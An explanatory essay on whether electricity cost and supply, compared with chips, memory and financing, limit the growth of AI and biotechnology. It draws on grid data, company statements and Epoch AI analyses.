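# Whether energy cost and supply limit the growth of AI and biotechnology

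## What energy has to do with AI and biotechnology, and what a limit means

The artificial intelligence models behind chatbots and coding assistants run in data centres, large buildings full of computers, and the biggest of these draw as much power as a city. Biotechnology, the use of living cells or their parts to make things, also needs energy, but for more varied purposes. A laboratory needs freezers and ventilation. A factory that grows microbes in steel tanks has to feed them, usually on sugar, and to stir, cool and sterilise the tanks. People disagree on whether the price or supply of energy will hold either industry back, partly because they use the word "limit" to mean different things.

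The pairing of AI and biotechnology comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, and Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. They describe a single wave of invention built on "two core technologies", AI and synthetic biology, by which they mean the ability to design new organisms or redesign existing ones. They include energy among the technologies surrounding those two, and write that it "rivals intelligence and life in its fundamental importance". They offer a deliberately crude equation: (Life + Intelligence) × Energy = Modern Civilization. They point to a steep fall in the price of solar power and, further off, to nuclear fusion.

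In their argument, the wave needs energy and should also help to supply it, since they expect the new technologies to bring "clean energy breakthroughs". Others have put the conclusion more strongly. According to survival8's *When the Wave Becomes a Superwave* (2026), a blog summary of the chapter, scarce energy stops being a bottleneck for data centres, robots and biological manufacturing once fusion or widely distributed renewables mature. Penguin, the book's publisher, advertises a world of "abundant energy". The equation alone supports a weaker conclusion. It makes energy a multiplier, so a shortage would do as much harm as a surplus would do good.

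### Power, energy and the cost of a plant

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and it is measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a heater rated at 1,000 watts, or one kilowatt, uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) in an hour. The usual units for data centres are the gigawatt (GW), which is a million kilowatts, and the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. Companies announce data centres in gigawatts, while national statistics come in terawatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running all year comes to 8.76 TWh. An average American household uses around 29 kWh a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. That is a steady 1.2 kilowatts, so one gigawatt matches the average use of about 830,000 homes.

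Few power plants run at full output all year. A plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. A 1 GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% produces 2.19 TWh a year, so four such farms would produce as much energy in a year as a data centre that draws a constant 1 GW uses. But if the data centre relied on those farms alone, it would still have no power at night. It needs firm power, meaning electricity available at any hour, whatever the weather. Gas and nuclear plants can provide it, and so can solar panels with enough storage, though Ostrovsky notes that today's battery systems run down after a few hours.

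To compare plants that differ in building cost, fuel and lifespan, analysts use the levelised cost of electricity (LCOE). It is the plant's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output, with both discounted, so that a dollar or a megawatt-hour counts for less the further off it lies:

LCOE = Σ [costₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ] ÷ Σ [outputₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ]

Here t is the year and r is the discount rate, roughly the yearly return that investors require. Suppose the solar farm above costs $1 billion to build, lasts 25 years and costs nothing to run. Its LCOE is about $39 per megawatt-hour (3.9 cents per kWh) at a discount rate of 7%, but about $26 at 3%, so interest rates matter a lot for plants with no fuel bill. If the capacity factor halves, either figure doubles. LCOE doesn't distinguish between a megawatt-hour at noon and one at midnight, and it usually leaves out the cost of the grid, so a plant with a low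 LCOE may not be able to serve a data centre cheaply.

### Inside a data centre

Some of the electricity that enters a data centre is used for cooling or lost in power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is all the electricity the site uses divided by what its computing equipment uses, so a perfect score is 1. The Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centres, gives a world average of around 1.6 and assumes 1.3 for the newer sites that house most generative AI. On a 160-megawatt grid connection, a PUE of 1.6 leaves 100 megawatts for computing and a PUE of 1.3 leaves 123. An operator who cannot get more power can therefore do more computing by lowering the site's PUE.

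AI involves two kinds of computation, training and inference. Training creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers as it works through a vast body of text. Suleyman (2026), in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*, writes that the computation used in training has grown a trillionfold since 2010, from roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations for early systems to over 10²⁶ for the largest models. Inference runs a finished model for its users. One reply takes about 100 trillion operations, by Ostrovsky's account. A 100-word message to a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model, which is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

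Most of the electricity probably goes to inference. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 0.31 TWh, or 1 GW for about 13 days. AI-focused data centres used 500 times as much in 2025. This comparison somewhat understates training's share because it counts only the final run. As Ostrovsky points out, developers use many times as much computation on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release. The split between training and inference affects the kind of power a site needs, because a big training run requires a high, sustained supply.

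### The present scale

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. That is about 1.5% of the world's electricity and close to what Germany generates in a year. AI-focused sites used 155 TWh, or 0.5% of the world's electricity, and the rest went to email, streaming, banking and other online services. Electricity makes up only about a fifth of the world's primary energy, which also includes fuel for cars, furnaces and boilers, so AI's share of all energy is between 0.1% and 0.2%.

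These totals are uncertain. S&P Global, a data company, estimates 788 TWh for the same year. Its figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out, and Our World in Data estimates that mining explains up to two-thirds of the gap. The rest seems to come from differences in method. S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes how heavily operators use it, while the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly. Neither publishes its calculations in much detail.

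In terms of power, Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. New York State needs about 31 GW at its peak, and the Netherlands 19. The researchers took the number of AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold, multiplied it by each chip's rated maximum power, and multiplied again by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overheads. (The 2.5 is not a PUE. It starts from the chips alone, whereas PUE starts from all the computing equipment, networking included.)

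Thirty gigawatts running all year would use 263 TWh, far more than the IEA's 155 TWh for AI-focused sites. Both figures can be right, because 30 GW is the most the chips could draw if all of them ran at full power at once, at the end of a year of rapid growth. The IEA's figure covers the whole year, when the average stock of chips was smaller and often ran below full power. The line between AI-focused and ordinary data centres is also blurred. Multiplying announced gigawatts by 8.76 to get terawatt-hours per year will overstate consumption for the same reasons.

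Data centres' share of electricity demand also varies widely by place, which a worldwide figure does not show. They use about 5% of the electricity in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. A grid operator in Virginia has to plan for that demand and cannot draw on spare power in another part of the world.

### Four kinds of limit

Energy can limit an industry's growth in four ways. It can cost so much that the product is no longer profitable. The available power plants and fuel can fall short of demand. Even when new power plants are possible and affordable, the wires, transformers and permits can take longer to get than the data centre takes to build. Residents or their governments can also refuse to accept the power lines, the pollution or the effect on their bills.

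Evidence against one of these limits often has no bearing on another. Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity, which is a good reason to doubt a worldwide shortage but doesn't mean that a data centre in Virginia will get a quick connection. One limit can also turn into another. A company that will not wait for the grid can install its own gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis, which replaces the delay with an added cost. According to an analysis that Ostrovsky cites, concentrations of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, then rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. Such pollution is one of the things residents object to.

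Whichever form it takes, an energy shortage slows growth only if energy is the binding constraint, meaning that more energy would speed growth up and more of the other inputs would not. For example, a company might have 100,000 AI chips, each needing 2 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment, and a grid connection of 150 megawatts. It could run only 75,000 of the chips. Power is the binding constraint here, because another 10,000 chips would add nothing, while another 10 megawatts would bring 5,000 idle chips into use. If the connection grew to 250 megawatts, all the chips would run with 50 megawatts to spare, and chips would become the binding constraint. Suleyman and Bhaskar's equation can't represent this switch, because it multiplies two factors, so more of either always helps.

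A cheap input can still limit growth. Suppose each chip in the example, with its equipment, costs $10,000 a year to own and brings in $15,000, and electricity costs 8 cents per kWh. Running a chip all year takes 17,520 kWh, which costs about $1,400, or roughly an eighth of the total cost, so a modest price rise would hardly matter to the company. But each of the 25,000 idle chips still costs $10,000 a year and earns nothing, so the company would pay up to 86 cents per kWh, more than ten times the going rate, to run them. Economists call this the shadow price, the value of one more unit of a scarce input.

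Grid operators generally allot connections through a waiting list, the interconnection queue, so the company can't simply outbid others as it could in many markets. A higher offer also doesn't make a transformer arrive this year. Electricity is a small share of AI's costs, which Ostrovsky takes as a sign that companies able to pay for chips will probably manage to pay for power. That settles the question of price, but not how long the companies will wait for power.

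One test of whether the price of energy limits growth is revenue per kilowatt-hour, which is what a product earns for each unit of electricity used to make it. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by the finance chief of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compares the company's growth in computing with its growth in sales. As The American Bazaar reports the figures, computing capacity rose from 0.2 GW in 2023 to about 1.9 GW in 2025, and annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. At full power all year, 1.9 GW would use 16.6 TWh, which gives about $1.20 per kWh. The true figure is probably higher, since computers seldom draw their maximum power.

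Average US electricity prices have stayed between roughly 15 and 20 cents per kWh since 2000, after inflation. If a seller that earned $1.20 in revenue per kWh paid 15 cents for electricity and the price doubled, the increase would take an eighth of its revenue. A hypothetical microbial chemical that sold for $2 a kilogram and needed 10 kWh per kilogram would earn 20 cents per kWh, and the same increase would take three-quarters of its revenue. Real products also differ in revenue per kWh, which is the main reason there is no single answer for biotechnology. Revenue per kWh doesn't measure profit, and a company with a high figure can still wait as long as any other for a grid connection.

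Views differ on whether energy limits growth. The first is that electricity is the main limit. According to a New York Times report quoted in MishTalk's *Electricity Costs Are Soaring and AI Will Make Matters Worse*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that power was "the single biggest constraint". The second is that power is tight, but chips, memory or money will run short sooner. The third, which is closest to the view in *The Coming Wave*, is that cheap renewable energy will remove the limit.

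## The case that electricity is what limits AI

Policy researchers and AI companies have developed the view that Jassy gave Amazon's investors into a fuller argument. At its strongest it has four steps:

1. AI systems become more capable as developers use more computation.
2. Computation needs power in proportion, less whatever chips and software gain in efficiency.
3. Power grids grow far more slowly than the computation that AI companies want to run.
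4. So the supply of power sets the pace of AI.

*Build AI in America* (2025) is a set of proposals to the US government from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It says that AI capabilities "continue to grow predictably" with the computation and energy used in training, citing public data and Anthropic's own research.

In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Maryam Cope gives the name "Watt's Law" to a rule of thumb that AI capability scales with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. She measures efficiency in tokens per joule. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model handles, and a joule is the energy used by one watt in one second. For decades, she explains, computing improved without using much more power, because engineers fitted ever more transistors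 on a chip and the smaller transistors ran at lower voltage. Voltages stopped falling in the mid-2000s because lowering them further made the transistors leak current and become unreliable.

If capability means output, the law is simple arithmetic:

tokens per second = watts × tokens per joule

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts and produces one token per joule produces 100 million tokens a second. Like Suleyman and Bhaskar's equation, this calculation can't show which input is scarce, since it also holds for a data centre that draws less power because half its racks are empty.

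Cope cites slow grid connections and the industry's own warnings as evidence that power is the scarce factor. ASML, which makes the machines that print the smallest transistors, told investors in 2024 that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability" unless the industry dealt with cost and power. She finds this telling because ASML has so much invested in shrinking transistors. But ASML also told those investors that AI would "demand an acceleration of Moore's law", the steady shrinking of transistors, which requires the machines ASML sells.

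Efficiency gains can be large, but power use still rises if computation grows faster. A company that doubles its computation every year while improving efficiency by 40% uses 43% more power each year. In July 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that the company had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistant's workloads since January. Amy Hood, the finance chief, said on the same call that Microsoft almost immediately sells the capacity that such gains free up. Efficiency has therefore let Microsoft serve more customers without removing its need for more power.

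### Why the grid carries the argument

The argument depends most on the claim about the grid. Computation improves models and uses power in every country, but this wouldn't limit AI companies if utilities could add power as fast as the companies add chips. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that American utilities can't. It calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing and treats even advanced chips as a secondary concern. US electricity consumption has barely grown since 2007, so utilities and regulators have little recent experience building for growth. Developers now care most about "speed-to-power", the time a site waits for electricity, which can reach seven years in Northern Virginia.

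US generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but the country may still have no more power to offer when demand peaks. These are nameplate figures, the most that the plants could produce. Grid planners count only the share of each plant's capacity that they expect to be available at peak demand. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts 95% of a nuclear plant's nameplate capacity, 84% of a coal plant's, 78% of a gas plant's, 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. By this measure, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar.

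CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that effective capacity had not grown since 2010 and may have fallen. It acknowledges that this method is rough, since other grids use other percentages. It concludes that the country has essentially no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of effective capacity in the same region.

Comparing growth rates can exaggerate the problem. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports figures from the insurance broker Howden that show data centres' demand for power growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. But data centres use only about 5% of American electricity, so 19% growth in their demand equals about 1% of the national supply, or half of the grid's annual growth. If both rates held, data centres would take all of the grid's growth after about five years, leaving none for new factories or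 electric cars. In Virginia, where data centres already use more than a quarter of the electricity, the same rates would produce a shortfall immediately.

American companies have also built much faster in the past, installing over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, as CSIS notes. Repeating this now would be hard, because turbine makers already have orders to fill past 2028, and CSIS expects a plant ordered in 2025 to open in 2030 at the earliest. The argument that electricity limits AI is therefore strongest for the rest of this decade, and it gives much less reason to expect a permanent limit.

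### Forecasts of the need

Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. Epoch AI put the world's AI capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Among the outside forecasts Anthropic cites, one from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, expected AI in the United States to need 56 GW by 2028, not counting cooling. Anthropic also cites the RAND Corporation, a think tank, which projected 117 GW worldwide. The United States accounts for almost half of the power that data centres use.

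Anthropic also estimated total demand by starting with the power needed to train one model. It expected a single training run to use an entire 5 GW data centre in 2028. A handful of American companies would each want a similar amount of power, bringing the total for training to 20 to 25 GW, and many experts expected inference to need at least as much again.

These calculations show what the companies hope to run, not that they will lack the electricity to run it. RAND extrapolated from AI chip production, so its figure assumes the chips will be available. Anthropic also assumes that the United States must keep pace with AI's growth worldwide. Such forecasts change fast. One from 2023 put the worldwide need in 2028 at only 14 to 19 GW. Even Anthropic expected electricity to start limiting AI around 2028, while CSIS, also writing in 2025, held that it already did.

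Anthropic had an interest in the answer too, because a large estimate helps to justify the requests it makes in the same document. It asks the government to lease federal land to data centres, which would spare them state and local zoning, and to speed up environmental reviews. It also wants the government to be able to order grid connections for projects that matter to national security. Outside forecasts are similar or larger, so self-interest probably didn't produce the estimate, but accepting the estimate doesn't require accepting Anthropic's proposals.

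The research firm Gartner (2026), which is not seeking permits, warned in June that AI capacity is "now constrained by power availability" and that the grid will not be able to supply the data centres planned by 2030. Gartner (2024) had already predicted that power would constrain 40% of existing AI data centres by 2027. But in June it also forecast that the electricity use of AI servers would rise by 84% in 2026, from 95 to 175 TWh. Power can limit AI during such growth only in the sense that companies would otherwise have grown even faster.

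### The chips that Microsoft could not plug in

The best-known testimony comes from a late-2025 podcast interview with Nadella and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The host asked whether they agreed with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, that there was no chance of a computing glut in the next two to three years. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* reports Nadella's answer that Microsoft's biggest problem was power, and that it could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He was short of "warm shells", which are empty data-centre buildings with power and water ready for use. OpenAI has called on the federal government to build 100 GW of generating capacity a year, about two and a half times what the United States added in 2024.

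A power shortage would leave chips idle, but so could a construction delay, because a warm shell is a building as well as a power supply. Hood also left both possibilities open in October 2025, when she told analysts that Microsoft had been short of "the space or the power" and not really of processors, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

Microsoft may have caused some of the delay itself. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* describes a 1.5 GW slowdown in the company's own construction and says managers changed course sharply once they realised their mistake. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) instead suggests that Microsoft slowed its building because it couldn't get power. Nadella's remark is consistent with both accounts. He also said the difficulty was finishing buildings "close to power", which sounds more like a shortage of connected sites than of power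 stations. S&P Global's *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (2026) likewise names grid connection as the main constraint in the United States, ahead of generating capacity.

Nadella was answering a question about a possible glut, and investors would much rather hear that a company lacks power than that it has bought too many chips. The amount companies pay to avoid waiting for power is better evidence. CSIS points out that the gas generators xAI rented in Memphis cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large power plant on the grid. xAI presumably accepted that expense because it expected waiting to cost more.

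In October 2025, Microsoft's executives expected to be short of capacity until at least June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*). On the April 2026 earnings call, they extended that to at least the end of the year (Microsoft, 2026). By then, though, Hood was talking about getting processors and storage installed, and she attributed about $25 billion of the year's planned $190 billion of investment to higher component prices.

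In July, Microsoft (2026) reported that it had added a gigawatt of capacity in each of the last two quarters. Over the year, it had also nearly halved the time it took to put newly arrived AI chips to use in its largest regions. That time would probably have lengthened if a growing number of chips had been waiting for a place to be installed. According to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company was giving chips to Copilot that month before customers of Azure, its cloud service. Computing was evidently scarce, but this kind of rationing doesn't show which input was in short supply.

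Observers still disagreed in the following months about what Microsoft lacked. In August, eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) identified the shortage as powered data-centre space, which extra chips alone could not provide. Jon Peddie Research's *Memory efficiency becomes AI's constraint* reports that a month later the Microsoft executive Rani Borkar described memory as a constraint on the whole system. Whatever the shortage was, it held Azure back, but Azure's growth still sped up. Revenue was 40% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026 and 43% higher in the second. In the third it was 48% higher, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026).

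### The comparison with China

People who think power is the limit often point to China. According to Anthropic, China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about a tenth as much. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology who toured the country's AI centres, reported that people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Roytburg, 2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*).

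The 400 GW overstates the firm power that China gained, because it is a nameplate figure and 2024 was a record year for Chinese wind and solar. But even if all of it were solar and counted at only 13%, as in PJM's planning, China would still have added 52 GW of effective capacity, more than the roughly 40 GW that the United States added before any discount. PJM's percentage reflects conditions on its own grid, so 52 GW is only a rough guide to China.

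Rising demand will also absorb much of China's new supply. David Fishman, an expert on China's electricity whom Roytburg interviewed, says the country's demand grows each year by more than Germany's annual consumption. The reserve margin, the capacity a grid has beyond its peak demand, is therefore a better guide than new supply to what remains for data centres. Fishman puts it at 80% to 100% in China and around 15% on American regional grids. A margin that counts solar farms at their full rating would overstate the spare capacity on a winter evening, but Fishman says China also has idle coal plants it can use. He thinks Chinese planners see data centres as a useful way to "soak up oversupply".

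China has power to spare but trails the United States in AI computing, mainly because it has too few good chips. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China's situation is the reverse of what Nadella described at Microsoft. The United States accounts for almost half of the power that the world's data centres use, and American companies develop most of the leading models, so power alone does not set the pace.

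Plentiful power can make up for part of that, because developers can train a model on a larger number of weaker chips if they can afford the extra electricity. Cope expects such workarounds to weaken the export controls from "hard stops" to "cost taxes". Gartner (2025) also considers China better placed than the United States, partly because its servers use power more efficiently, which is hard to reconcile with Cope's description of domestic chips as wasteful. Either way, a Chinese company that already has spare power and cannot buy enough chips would gain little from another power station.

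## The case that chips, memory and money run short first

Some analysts think American AI companies, like their Chinese rivals, will run short of chips, memory or money before electricity, contrary to what Nadella's remark suggests. In a December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think".

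The case for this view depends on three premises: the country could plausibly add as much power as AI needs, AI companies will pay what it costs, and they have enough ways to get it in time.

The amount of power AI needs looks manageable for the next few years. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a projection that American AI data centres will need 50 GW by 2030, up from 5 GW in 2025. She means this as a warning, but the extra 45 GW over five years is only slightly more than the nameplate capacity the United States added in 2024 alone, which was about 40 GW.

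Electricity is a small part of what AI costs, so companies can afford to pay well over the usual rate. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a large training run would cost around 40% as much as the chips. That is a lot of money, but leaving the chips idle would cost more. Levitt and Giuffre, energy market analysts at S&P Global, expect data centres' growth to exceed what the American grid can supply, but they don't expect the demand to go unmet. They think the shortage will let suppliers earn a premium for delivering power quickly, or at the hours and places where the grid is tightest.

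The third premise is the weakest. Companies can build power plants at the data centre, or get connected to the grid sooner by agreeing to cut their use when it is strained. The IEA thinks on-site gas plants may power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A more optimistic SemiAnalysis report, *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), raises the possibility of more than 40 GW by 2028. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an online summary of his views, co-author Dylan Patel thinks the United States can add 20 GW a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. At that rate the extra 45 GW would take a little over two years.

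SemiAnalysis also says that the grid can't keep up, so its optimism about power depends on companies bypassing it. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft, which had chips it could not plug in, signed contracts for over 5 GW of on-site capacity in 2026. Contracted capacity still has to be built, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation would be faster for many large data centres while gas turbines are scarce. A company that outbids others for a turbine gets power sooner, but the total supply of turbines won't grow until manufacturers expand production.

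### Why memory is scarce

An AI chip is an assembly of several chips. A processor does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the numbers it works on. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory chips and running thousands of tiny vertical connections through them. They mount the processor and the memory stacks together in a step called advanced packaging, usually on a shared base with very fine wiring. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging is enough to delay the finished product.

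AI needs this kind of memory because a model has to move a huge amount of data for every word it produces. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading the whole model once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack must do this for each new token, so the reading takes roughly 870 milliseconds for a reply of 1,000 tokens.

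The rack can serve many users with the same reading. In a simplified version of the calculation, each user who sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000 adds half a millisecond of further reading and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. If B users share the rack, and reading and arithmetic go on at the same time, then:

time for one batch = the larger of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the reading takes 919. The processors would therefore be idle more than four-fifths of the time, even with all the electricity they could use. Arithmetic becomes the slower part only beyond about 870 users. Software can ease the memory limit. In one common method, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so one reading yields several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a rack's total output by 1.6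 to 2 times.

Expanding memory production usually takes years. A manufacturer has to build a factory with extremely clean air, order machines that only a few companies make, and then adjust the process until enough of the chips work. Manufacturers also have reason to hesitate, because a factory they order during a shortage may open during a glut.

In April 2026 the IEA reported that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had developed over the previous six months, and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. Chips in general were still scarce this autumn. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that the organization's guide to AI chips, updated on November 18, explains "why demand continues to outstrip supply".

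The gap between demand for computing and its supply may be widening. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for inference grows 3.4-fold a year, while signs of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, grow about tenfold. These signs are rough, since a token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model. The supply estimate is based on the number of chips sold, so it assumes that every chip has power. The comparison is therefore good evidence that computing is scarce, but it doesn't show as clearly that a shortage of chips is the reason.

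### Whether the money will last

The hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest data centres (such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta), spent $156.1 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the previous quarter. If that trend continues, spending would reach $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, puts 2026 spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2% of the country's GDP.

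The IEA says such investments are now too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building depends partly on what lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn. Companies also have to order much of their computing before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that buying too much erodes a company's margins, while buying too little loses it customers. In April Anthropic had bought too little, and its paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

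Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test of how much lenders will provide. The company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan, and investors agreed to provide much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of computers that use TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The borrower, a company that exists only for this deal, buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the equipment. Broadcom, a chip company that gains from each sale, has also promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

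The interest rates give an idea of what that promise is worth. Lenders accepted 5.75% on the largest portion, $24 billion with Broadcom's support, but wanted 8.5% on $4.5 billion without it. At the higher rate, interest on the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. Broadcom's support explains only part of the difference, because the lenders of the $24 billion also get repaid first.

The other $15.2 billion will pay for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a company that supplies AI computing, will rent them for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. Together, the two sets of loans come to around $45 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the estimate of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

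Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The deals show that investors will lend very large sums to a young company, but mostly when a richer company shares the risk. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, Broadcom and Google might have to honour their promises just as their own sales of chips and computing fell, so this kind of finance could disappear quickly. Developers without such a backer may already be short of money. The Information calls capital the "primary bottleneck" in an article about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three smaller companies that rent out AI computing.

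Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how a shortage of computing can become a financial problem. Fortune reported in November, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. In its securities filing, Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Epoch AI puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, well over half of revenue. Anthropic paid high prices because it needed computing at short notice, and it could evidently still find the money. But it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so its revenue will have to keep growing fast to cover it.

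A leading AI developer can also outbid other users for chips and so expand its computing power faster than the world's chip supply grows, for as long as investors will pay for it. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI, the most advanced models, so other users hold much of the capacity a leading developer could bid for.

### How an earlier ranking has fared

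In a 2024 study, Epoch AI tried to rank the limits that could stop developers from enlarging their training runs about fourfold a year, the rate at the time, until 2030. For each limit, it estimated the largest training run that would still be possible, measured in arithmetic operations. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Limit | Largest training run possible by 2030 |
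|---|---|
| Power, from data centres across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency, the delays between steps that must follow one another | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit AI training first and chips second, with a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations still feasible. The estimated ranges for the two limits overlap heavily, so this ranking was a judgement based on the middle of each range.

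The estimate for power began with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training had used 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double that, and training runs to last three times as long. (A longer run needs less power, though not less energy.) Multiplied together, these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

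27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI's best guess was that the leading American company could gather about 8 GW for one run, so there wasn't much to spare.

Power for AI data centres has so far grown faster than the study assumed. The study assumed that AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, or 47% a year, which implies around 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that AI data centres worldwide had reached 30 GW by that date. The United States accounts for nearly half of the power used by all data centres. If its share of AI data centre power was similar, it already had about 15 GW.

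The study named HBM and advanced packaging as the limits on chip production in 2024, and HBM is short again two years later. Demand for chips still exceeds supply, and higher component prices are adding to Microsoft's costs. If power were the scarcer input across the industry, unused chips would pile up and buyers would eventually stop competing for more. The study ranked power first and chips second, and that order therefore looks reversed for 2026. Its low ranking of data and latency has held up better. Neither was on the IEA's April list of what AI companies were scrambling for, which named electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital.

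The study was about 2030, though, and power may yet become the main limit again. A later Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers also found that companies could probably get the chips and capital they needed but might run into power constraints by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

### Limits that take turns

People who regard power as the main problem can accept all the evidence about memory and reply that the shortage is temporary. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from a Stanford laboratory, puts the relation between the two limits in a short formula:

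power in use = the smaller of (power available) and (power the chips can draw)

Suppose a country can connect 14 GW of new data centres a year but gets only enough chips for 12 GW, so chips are the binding constraint. If memory makers then raise output and chip supply grows by half, the chips could draw 18 GW, but only 14 GW of them could run. Power would become the binding constraint. Because the two limits are so close together, a 50% increase in chips would raise the computing added each year by only 17%.

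Hazy Research argued in late 2025 that power was already the limiting factor in the United States. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reported in October that the bank Goldman Sachs had given a similar warning. According to Horton, if American AI data centres grew tenfold again after 2030, they would need 500 GW by 2035 and would use more electricity in a year than all American users now buy.

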